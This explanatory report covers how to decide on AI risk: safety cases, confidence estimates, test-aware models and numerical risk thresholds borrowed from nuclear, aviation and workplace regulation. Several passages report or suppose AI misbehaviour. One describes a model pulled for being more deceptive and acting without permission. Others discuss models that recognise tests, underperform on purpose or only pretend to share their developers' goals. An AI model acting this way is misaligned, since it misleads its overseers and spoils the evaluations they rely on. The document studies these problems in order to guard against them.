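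Nordhaus offers a test for any of these cases. A city that plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. Its planners can repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. If the required distance levels off, they can safely ignore rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, the decision depends on the tail, and they need another way to choose.

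### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Suppose a developer can release an AI model, restrict access to it, or hold it back, and nobody can agree on how likely each outcome is. The table gives hypothetical results for society in billions of dollars.

| Choice | Harmless | Criminals misuse it | Catastrophic misuse | A pandemic it could help to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +10 | −20 | −500 | 0 |
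| Restrict | +6 | −2 | −100 | −50 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | −300 |

**Regret** is the difference between a choice's result and the best result possible in the same scenario. Under **minimax regret**, the developer picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. If only the first two scenarios count, the largest regrets are 20 for releasing, 4 for restricting and 10 for holding back, so the developer restricts access. Adding catastrophic misuse raises the largest regret to 500 for releasing and 100 for restricting but leaves it at 10 for holding back, so the developer holds the AI model back. Adding the pandemic raises the regret from holding back to 300, so the developer goes back to restricting access. Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so a scenario with a one in a trillion chance counts as much as a likely one.

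**Precautionary rules** put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. Under a mild version, uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious danger. A strict version requires the developer to choose the option with the least bad worst case. In this example, that means withholding the AI model until the pandemic is added to the list, when restricting access has the better worst case. Weitzman regarded his theorem as a form of precautionary principle but asked whether it would "freeze all progress" if taken literally. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a regulator should not impose the harshest rules merely because someone can imagine a world-ending outcome.

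In **robust decision making**, developed largely at RAND, analysts test a plan against thousands of combinations of assumptions to find the conditions in which it fails. They then revise and retest it, aiming for a plan that works acceptably in most cases rather than perfectly in one. Suppose a $100 million programme would halve successful attacks on hospitals. With 20 attempts a year and defences that fail one time in ten, it pays for itself only if AI gives decisive help in more than one attempt in five. Officials who disagree about that share now know that measuring it would settle their argument. They could also start with a smaller programme and expand it if the measured share exceeds one in five.

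All three approaches require somebody to decide which scenarios to include. Robust decision making makes this less arbitrary by covering many combinations of inputs, but analysts still choose the range of each input. A plan that works in 90 per cent of the combinations may not have a 90 per cent chance of working, because some combinations may be more likely than others. Leaving out a scenario because it seems too far-fetched is also a judgement about probability, even if nobody gives a number. Decision-makers can at least publish the scenarios they rejected, with their reasons, and say which of them would have changed the decision.

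## Safety cases: arguing that a system is safe enough

After listing the hazards, estimating the risks and adding safeguards, a developer must decide whether to go ahead. In some industries, it must first convince someone else in writing that the system is safe enough. A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry has formally used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

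Before safety cases were introduced, companies usually demonstrated safety by following design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a company could follow the rules without assessing the whole system. With a safety case, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the company's argument shows otherwise.

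### The parts of a case

For the household boiler, the **top claim** might be that the boiler is acceptably safe for this family over the next year. The **context** specifies what the claim depends on, such as the type of boiler, the position of the flue and what counts as acceptable. The **sub-claims** each cover one hazard: exhaust will not reach a bedroom, and gas will not collect in the kitchen. The **argument** explains why the sub-claims are enough to support the top claim, in this case because a hazard search found no other way for the boiler to kill anyone. The **evidence** might be an inspection certificate and a test of the alarm. A **defeater** is a doubt that would undermine a claim if correct. For example, the inspector may have come on a calm day, when no wind was pushing exhaust back down the flue.

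Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram, with the overall claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two main notations use different names for the same parts.

| Part | Claims-Arguments-Evidence | Goal Structuring Notation |
|---|---|---|
| What the writer wants to show | Claim | Goal |
| Why the lower claims are enough | Argument, with a side-claim | Strategy, with a justification |
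| Test results and other data | Evidence | Solution |
| Setting and definitions | Usually in the wording of the claims | Context |

Goal Structuring Notation is widely used in high-risk industries. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. The choice of notation matters less than whether the writer explains why the evidence supports each claim. Writers can easily put a test result under a claim and leave readers to work out the connection.

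### A small case, and its weakest link

Suppose a company wants to offer a small AI model through its website. It claims that, over the next year, the model will not give criminals serious help in attacking hospital networks. The claim's context defines serious help as raising an attack's chance of success by more than a tenth, compared with the tools criminals already have. The company supports the claim with four sub-claims, whose evidence is invented for this example.

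| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Any help would have to come at one of five listed steps | Records of past attacks, checked by hospital security staff | The model may help at a step that nobody listed |
| Testers got no useful help from the model at any step | Low scores on realistic tasks for all five steps | The tasks may leave out something that criminals do |
| Criminals will get no more out of the model than the testers did | 200 hours of work by skilled testers with hacking tools | Criminals may find a better method, or the model may have held back |
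| This will stay true for a year | Past gains from better tools, plus a safety margin | A new tool may add more than the margin |

The argument is that if testers got no useful help at any step, and criminals will do no better all year, then criminals will get no serious help. The logic is sound, but the third sub-claim, that criminals will do no better than testers, has weak support. Suppose one way of wording requests gets the model to give serious help with a crime, and finding it takes 2,000 hours on average. Testers who try for 200 hours have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If a thousand criminals try for ten hours each, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can sell the method to the others.

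The company could strengthen the case by giving testers more time or letting them retrain the model to remove any reluctance to help. It could also narrow the claim. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow a margin for a year of better tools and prompting, and require a new case once improvements have used up that margin.

Writing out the case also exposes a gap in the definition of serious help, which covers the chance that an attack succeeds but not the number of attacks. If the model let the same gangs attack twice as many hospitals, the damage could double while every claim in the table remained true.

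### Four arguments from 2024, and what became of them

The small case is an inability argument, one of four types that Joshua Clymer and three co-authors set out in 2024 in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. Their paper shaped much of the later work on AI safety cases.

- **Inability**: the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a template of this kind for computer crime later in 2024. The argument can still work for small models. For leading ones it has become hard to defend in computer crime, since models from four developers broke into real systems during tests in 2026.
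- **Control**: safeguards around the system would prevent the harm even if the system tried to cause it, and researchers have published a sketch of such a case.
- **Trustworthiness**: the system could cause the harm but would not. Developers want to make this argument but can't yet rely on it. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company acknowledges that it cannot yet fully depend on a model's alignment (its tendency to act as intended) during research, so it relies heavily on isolating the model from the internet.
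- **Deference**: AI advisers with a good record of judgement conclude that the system is safe, and people accept their conclusion. This remains mostly an idea. Developers already use AI monitors to look for bad behaviour, but that is a much smaller step than letting AI systems decide whether a successor is safe. The advisers might also share the successor's faults, as AI judges share blind spots.

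The list roughly follows rising capability. Once a model is too capable for an inability argument, its developer needs one of the others, which require evidence that is much harder to collect. A trustworthiness argument can also fail in practice. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

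### Have AI researchers borrowed only the name?

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety-engineering tradition, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. Their main criticism is that most writers on AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

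They also criticise proposals to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, since companies adopted safety cases partly to escape fixed rules. They object to writing a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the next. They note that none of the AI safety-case research they cite had gone through formal peer review.

They use Goal Structuring Notation to sketch the kind of safety case they would prefer. Its top goal is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe in a stated setting. Below it are two dangers: output that helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each danger, the developer must show that its controls are sufficient during development, at release and afterwards.

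For weapons, the evidence includes the effect of filtering dangerous material out of the training data during development, limits on what unverified users can do at release, and monitoring results after release. For pretence, the developer measures whether training made the model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reaches its answers, looks inside the model for signs that it detects when it is being tested, and checks its monitors against human reviewers. All the measurements are left as "X%" for a developer to fill in.

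The sketch includes a place for early decisions, which the small hospital case did not. But suppose a developer fills in one blank by reporting that filtering cut harmful answers by 90 per cent. That could be a fall from 10,000 a year to 1,000, or from ten to one. Neither reduction shows that the controls are sufficient until someone states how many harmful answers would be tolerable and why. Feakins and colleagues criticise the cybercrime template for putting evidence directly under a claim with no argument connecting them, and their own sketch has a similar gap.

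Tests will matter more in a safety case for AI than in one for aircraft, however early the developer starts writing it. AI developers do not design a model's internal logic, so they have to test the finished model to find out whether an early step such as filtering worked.

### What developers do now

Buhl and colleagues distinguish safety cases from the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish. A framework is a company's general policy, such as a promise to add protections when any model reaches a certain level of ability. A safety case concerns one system, and it has to show both that the company followed its policy and why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

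The UK AI Security Institute has used sketches and templates to develop these arguments in more detail. Its researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knows how to produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The open questions they list include how to word the top claim, how to measure confidence in an argument, and whether future models could deliberately do badly in tests.

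On 28 September 2026, OpenAI moved the discussion from release to training with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new abilities bring new and complex behaviour.

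Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's release or its use inside the company.

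By November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. This answers part of the complaint by Feakins and colleagues, since the argument is made earlier, when the developer can still change the training. The documents are safety cases in the full sense only if they contain an argument that a critic could attack, rather than mainly a list of precautions.

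In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for more capable models. It said that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, that a safety case should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. In February 2026, it rebuilt its safety policy around Risk Reports, which discuss the dangers of its models and the protections against them.

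A Risk Report can contain most of what goes into a safety case: a description of the system, evidence, and reasoning that connects the two. A good Risk Report can conclude that a danger is moderate and growing, but a safety case with that finding fails unless it also shows that a moderate danger is acceptable. To count as a safety case, a Risk Report would need a limit fixed beforehand and an argument that the risk is below it.

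Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, one of his reasons was that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is.

### How confident should a reader be?

A reader who finds no error in a safety case may still doubt it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to judging a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun are wrong one time in 20, a listener can be 95 per cent confident in the next one. AI safety cases have no such track record, so Barrett and colleagues tried to work out the confidence from the parts of the argument. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to the cybercrime template.

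The method starts with logic. If a critic raises a doubt and nobody can settle it, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, all the way to the top. Only when the argument is sound do the analysts assign probabilities. A claim that depends on several parts is true only if every part is true, and there are two simple ways to combine them:

- **Product**: multiply the probabilities of all the parts. This assumes that the parts are independent.
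- **Sum of doubts**: subtract each probability from 1 to get a doubt, add up the doubts, and subtract the total from 1. The true confidence is at least this high.

Barrett and colleagues tested a seven-part fragment of the template, which concerned how fast a company could detect a new type of attack and switch off the AI. They used illustrative probabilities, including 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three main pieces of evidence. Multiplying the probabilities of all seven parts gave a confidence of about 0.2. Adding up the doubts and subtracting them from 1 gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. For 95 per cent confidence in the fragment, each part would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent. A complete case has many more parts, and with 50 parts at 99.3 per cent each, the product falls to about 70 per cent.

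Independence is the weak assumption here. If seven claims each have a probability of 95 per cent, multiplying gives a 70 per cent probability that all are true. But if all seven depend on the same test, and are true or false together, the correct figure is 95 per cent. When a writer offers two alternative arguments for one claim, a shared flaw instead makes the calculated confidence too high, as it does with layers of protection. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts, but the lower limit it gives holds however the doubts are related.

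A more serious problem is that confidence in an argument is different from the probability of harm. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define an unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million a year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Suppose a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in a developer's argument that its system is below this limit, and that the chance of such an event is 1 in 1,000 a year if the argument is wrong. The reviewer's overall estimate is then at least 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 500 times the limit. The estimate could fall below the limit only if the chance that the argument is wrong were below 1 in 10,000, and no current AI safety case comes close to that.

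Barrett and colleagues also tried estimating the probabilities with a panel of language models instead of human experts. This makes the procedure easier to repeat, but the estimates can still be wrong, and the earlier cyber study showed how far simulated experts can differ from real ones. Barrett and colleagues conclude that reliable numbers are very hard to get, but that trying to estimate them improves the safety case.

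The numbers are most useful for deciding what to work on. In the seven-part fragment, raising the weakest piece of evidence from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the product by half, while raising the piece already at 0.9 to certainty adds only 11 per cent. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers also consider how likely each doubt is to be correct and how much work it would take to settle.

Some doubts are hard to handle this way. The cybercrime template relies on monitoring after release to catch attacks nobody can foresee. If a reviewer doubts the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires somebody to assess the resulting risk, which means estimating the harm from attacks nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that society could recover from an attack the monitors missed.

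### Paper safety

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had treated it as paperwork and missed serious fire hazards. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents like this, which reassure readers without making anyone safer.

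This is **confirmation bias**, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that has to show a system is safe will naturally look for reasons why it is. AI companies face the same pressure, because a release date and a great deal of money depend on the answer. They also have no operating record comparable to the Nimrod's 30 years of flight, so an unwarranted belief in a model's safety rests on even less evidence.

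Feakins and colleagues reply that paper safety results from doing safety cases badly. In good practice, engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development, log every hazard, and name a person who accepts whatever risk remains. On this view, Greenblatt's criticism applies to the cases AI researchers have been writing, not to the method. This is fair up to a point, but experienced contractors working in an established system wrote the Nimrod's safety case, and they still did it badly.

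A better defence is to employ people to attack the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws in its reasoning. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This history doesn't show that reading both would fail, and an opposing document seems a natural remedy for bias in the original, provided its writers have the same access to the evidence as the safety case's writers.

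There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, as Buhl and colleagues note, citing work led by Ibrahim Habli, who also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Serious accidents are rare, and industries that adopt safety cases usually change other things at the same time, so the effect of safety cases is hard to isolate. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but for the same reasons they would probably have trouble telling if theirs had made no difference.

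In a smaller test, researchers could plant known errors in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find, as Murray and colleagues did with one reviewer of their cyber estimates. The researchers could then give the same facts to other reviewers as a plain report and compare the results. This would show whether the format helps people find mistakes, but not whether safety cases prevent accidents.

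The value of a review depends heavily on who the reviewers are. The managers with a veto under OpenAI's proposal work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI says that an internal advisory group, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, may also review decisions. These reviewers have the access and technical knowledge they need, and the veto gives the managers real power. But they may all rely on the same test results, so several approvals could give little more assurance than one. Buhl and colleagues propose that an independent third party review the case, and note that regulators would need to build the capacity to do so.

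Outside reviewers also need a standard to judge a safety case against. Carmakers can follow ISO 26262, an international standard that sets out how much work a given level of risk requires, but frontier AI has no equivalent. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. If the companies write the standard themselves, its independence will be in question even if the reviewers are independent.

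### Models that recognise tests

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests, but a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently. Engineers have no established way of correcting for this, because it doesn't happen when they test materials such as metal.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. If the tests are typical of real use, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of cases (3 divided by the number of tests). Now suppose the model recognised 900 of the tests and would have behaved well in them regardless. Only the other 100 tests are informative, so the upper limit rises to about 3 per cent. If the model recognised all 1,000, the developer has learned almost nothing about how it behaves in real use, even though the test results are the same.

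Inability arguments can fail if the model hides what it can do, as can trustworthiness arguments if it hides what it would do. OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for developers to track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that would block progress. The guidelines also propose hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model, so that training does not teach it to write reasoning that merely looks good. Feakins and colleagues include evidence from inside the model in their worked safety case for similar reasons.

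These measures help only if researchers can tell when a model has recognised a test. This is easiest when the model says so in its written reasoning. If it stops saying so after further training, the developer can't be sure whether it has stopped recognising tests or only stopped mentioning them. A safety case should record this doubt alongside every test result it could affect. If nobody can resolve the doubt, the strict logic of Assurance 2.0 would leave the top claim unsupported.

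### What a risk model can't do, and what a safety case can't

A safety case can give reasons to believe the numbers that a risk model produces. In the hospital example from earlier, the expected loss of $200 million a year came from three inputs. The calculation doesn't justify the figure of 20 attempts a year, or the assumption that no other kind of attack matters. The writer of a safety case has to state each of these assumptions as a claim and support it with evidence. A safety case can also cover matters that have no obvious numerical measure, such as who has the authority to stop a training run. It ends with a claim that somebody must accept or reject.

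A risk model is better than a safety case for comparisons. An analyst can use it to estimate that one safeguard saves $80 million a year and another $30 million, whereas two safety cases might only show that the system is acceptable with either safeguard. A risk model can also add up risks across systems. Suppose 40 AI models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a disaster, and each developer has a sound case that this is acceptable for its own model. The chance of at least one disaster is still about 4 per cent a year, and no individual developer has to justify that total.

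A risk model and a safety case work best together, with the risk model used as evidence for one of the safety case's claims. The model's estimate of harm must fall within the limit stated in the top claim, and critics can challenge either the estimate or the limit.

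## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A safety case can show that a risk is below some limit, but somebody has to choose the limit. Regulators have set these limits for reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, usually as public numbers that anyone can dispute. AI developers mostly choose their own limits and tend to state them as model capabilities instead of amounts of harm.

### The risk to one person

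The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, sorts risks into three bands. Its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out the figures for these bands, and HSE still publishes it as the approach its inspectors use.

| Band | One person's risk of death per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Change or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
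| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk until going further would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonable measure is available |

The boiler in the earlier example causes 12 expected deaths a year per million houses. With four people in each house, each person's annual risk of death is 3 in a million, which is tolerable. The carbon monoxide alarm lowers this risk to 0.75 in a million, which is broadly acceptable.

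Few British industries come near the upper limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work. Gas accidents killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is inside the lowest band. Even when the average risk is this low, a few people can face a much higher one, and HSE took firm action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

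The bands combine three approaches that HSE considers inadequate on their own. A fixed limit gives everyone the same minimum protection, but can lead regulators to plan for far-fetched worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits avoids waste, but sets no upper limit on the risk. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost, so furniture workshops would have to be as clean as medicine factories.

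HSE is stricter about new risks than existing ones. It advises against building most housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a risk above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. Refusing permission costs less than altering homes and factories that already exist. For the same reason, it makes sense to set a stricter limit for an AI model before training than after millions of people have come to depend on it.

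### Gross disproportion

In the tolerable band, a company must make the risk **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 case against Britain's National Coal Board. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may decline a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

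HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 25-year life and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE valued each death prevented at £1,336,800 in 2003, so the benefit of preventing the deaths is

20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684

The injuries bring the total to £9,283. HSE multiplies this by a disproportion factor, which is higher for greater risks but unlikely to exceed 10. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. By the same test, a landlord could decline the boiler's $2,000 monitoring contract, which costs 22 times its $90 benefit, but could not decline the $10 alarm.

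HSE also favours safety in other ways. The company must count benefits to everybody but only its own costs. It can't use the calculation to defend an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

This test is hard to apply to AI because the estimates are so uncertain. In the hospital example, the expected loss could plausibly be from $33 million to $1.2 billion a year. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, a developer using the low figure could reject a measure costing $1 billion that it would have to adopt if it used the high figure. In most industries HSE avoids such arguments by insisting on good practice from laws and published standards, whatever the estimated risk, but frontier AI has few such standards.

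### Accidents of different sizes

Two chemical plants can each expose 5,000 neighbours to the same individual risk of death, 1 in 100,000 a year, even though one might kill a single neighbour every 20 years on average and the other might kill all 5,000 at once every 100,000 years. Regulators who want to treat these plants differently need a second kind of limit in addition to the one on individual risk.

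A **frequency-severity curve** shows how often accidents that kill N or more people may happen. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces the idea in nuclear power to F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. In 1967 he proposed a limit that linked the frequency of reactor accidents to the amount of radioactive iodine they released.

HSE specifies one point on such a curve. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk from local industry, after improvements, was just tolerable. An analyst can extend the limit to other sizes of accident with the formula

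F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)ᵅ

where F(N) is the highest acceptable yearly frequency and α (alpha) measures extra aversion to large disasters.

| Deaths | Limit if α = 1 | Limit if α = 1.2 | Limit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 50 million |

If the exponent α is 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. In 1980, an advisory committee to the NRC proposed an α of 1.2 for early deaths from reactor accidents, which makes 1,000 deaths in one accident count as about 4,000 separate deaths. The committee also suggested pairing each limit with a lower goal, such as a limit of 10 cancer deaths and a goal of 2 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant producing the same amount of electricity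 would kill 10 to 200 people.

The NRC's final goals, adopted in 1986, compared reactor risk with everyday risk. For an average person living near a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the goal is 1 in 2 million. NRC staff note that this policy was not a regulation, though it influenced the agency's decisions. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan also report American benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large radioactive release.

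Under American and European guidance, each type of catastrophic failure in an aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours and attributed a tenth of these to failures in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the resulting rate, one per ten million hours, equally among them. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate how often each failure would happen from the failure rates of parts and the backups for each part.

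### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

An aircraft must also be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely such a failure is. Touzet and colleagues found a similar combination of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five industries they compared.

| Industry | Fixed element | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand specified accidents, such as a major coolant pipe break | Estimates of core damage, radioactive release and harm to the public |
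| Aviation | The aircraft must survive an engine failure during take-off | Ratings of the likelihood and severity of each hazard |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score software flaws by severity, largely ignoring the chance of an attack | Simulations of losses in dollars |
| Finance | Banks must pass tests based on a severe recession or market fall | Estimates of how much a bank could lose |
| US Navy submarines | Engineers must prove with verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Occasional estimates for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

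A finding that risk is acceptable is weakest in cybersecurity, because a severity score doesn't guarantee that a system will withstand an attack. The Navy has the strictest standard and does not accept probability estimates as grounds for certifying a submarine, because nobody can verify those estimates.

A limit on the chance of exceeding a given loss can ignore how much larger the loss could be. A bank's "value at risk", for instance, is the loss it expects not to exceed on, say, 95 per cent of days. This figure leaves out how bad the other days could be, so many banks also calculate the average loss on those days. An AI limit of "no more than a 1 per cent chance of losing over $1 billion" would have the same gap, since it would treat a $2 billion loss and human extinction alike.

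Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove that it is. None of the fixed requirements in the table achieves zero. For example, an aircraft that can climb on one engine can still crash for another reason. Touzet and colleagues also acknowledge that AI developers can't yet meet even the ordinary standard, partly because a model may find ways around a rule.

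### Limits on harm and limits on ability

A **risk threshold** limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as HSE's figures do. A **capability threshold** limits what an AI system can do, for example whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, explains that developers prefer capability thresholds because they can measure a model's abilities much more reliably than the harm it will cause. Risk thresholds are better justified in principle, however, because people care about harm. The paper therefore recommends that companies set a risk threshold first, derive a capability threshold from it, and rely mainly on the capability threshold for decisions.

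In the hospital example, suppose a government will accept an expected loss of $100 million a year from attacks that succeed because of AI. There are 20 attempts a year, defences fail one time in ten, and each success costs $500 million. If *h* is the share of attempts in which the model gives decisive help, the expected loss is

20 × *h* × 0.1 × $500 million = *h* × $1 billion

The capability threshold is therefore 10 per cent. If the number of attempts doubles, the threshold falls to 5 per cent, even though the model is the same. A company that kept its threshold at 10 per cent because it never checked the number of attempts would then be allowing twice the agreed loss.

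Chemical safety has long used substitutes like this. HSE limits the concentration of chemicals in workplace air because, for most of them, nobody can calculate the chance of illness at each dose. Where possible, toxicologists find the highest dose that causes no observed harm and lower it by a safety factor. If they can't identify a safe level, employers must stay below a maximum and then reduce exposure as far as is reasonably practicable. AI developers could copy this second rule. At present, a model just below a capability threshold may need far fewer safeguards than one just above it, although the two are almost equally dangerous.

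Specialists met at Oxford in 2025 to consider how to improve these thresholds. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend numerical limits on harm wherever the estimates are good enough, which they think is most likely in cybersecurity. Where the estimates aren't good enough, they say developers should define tiers using scenarios of harm, and use capability alone only as a last resort. Capability tests can miss a model's uneven strengths, and they give only a lower bound on what the model can do.

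Caputo and colleagues also want a safety buffer at each threshold, larger where measurements are poor or the possible harm is greater. If a test could understate by half the help a model gives to people attacking hospitals, a company with a 10 per cent threshold should act when it measures 5 per cent. They would repeat the classification from before training until after release, because new tools or a new group of attackers can make an old model more dangerous.

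### What the law requires

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to define and justify their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to a model's capabilities, but they need not include estimates of risk. Companies must leave a safety margin and must not proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable. The code does not set a maximum probability for any harm.

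California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. HSE's limit for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The California law defines the size of the harm but lets developers decide what probability is acceptable, though they must publish how they assess and manage the risk. Two companies could comply while one accepted a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident and the other accepted 1 in a million.

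### "Very low" and "low"

In system cards published in 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The higher rating might mean that the newer model is slightly more dangerous, a hundred times more dangerous, or that the company is less sure. To turn either rating into a number, a reader would need to know the harm it refers to, the period it covers and the range of probabilities it represents.

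Other organisations use similar words very differently. HSE calls a 1 in a million annual risk of death "very low", while the United Nations' climate panel uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10 per cent. If the annual chance of a disaster that kills 5,000 people were described as "low", the risk would be 500 times the limit in the table above (with α at 1) if "low" meant 1 in 1,000, but half the limit if it meant 1 in a million.

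Verbal ratings work well enough for ranking risks. In 1993, HSE studied crowd safety at a fair in Pinner, near London, and ranked the dangers from "very low" to "very high" to decide which to deal with first. The organisers only needed the order, but someone deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know whether the risk is below a limit. For that decision, even a range as broad as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year" would be more useful than a word.

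### A nuclear-style limit on extinction

If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. An analyst can therefore apply the individual limits directly, or extend HSE's limit for 50 deaths to 8 billion, but the two methods give very different answers.

| Rule | Highest acceptable chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| HSE's individual limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
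| NRC's goal for prompt deaths | 1 in 2 million |
| HSE's 50-death limit, extended with α = 1 | 1 in 800 billion |
| HSE's 50-death limit, extended with α = 1.2 | 1 in 35 trillion |

HSE's individual risk limit looks far too loose for a disaster that affects everyone at once, and HSE never intended it to be used alone for one. An annual 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, whereas HSE's limit for 50 deaths at an industrial site amounts to 0.01.

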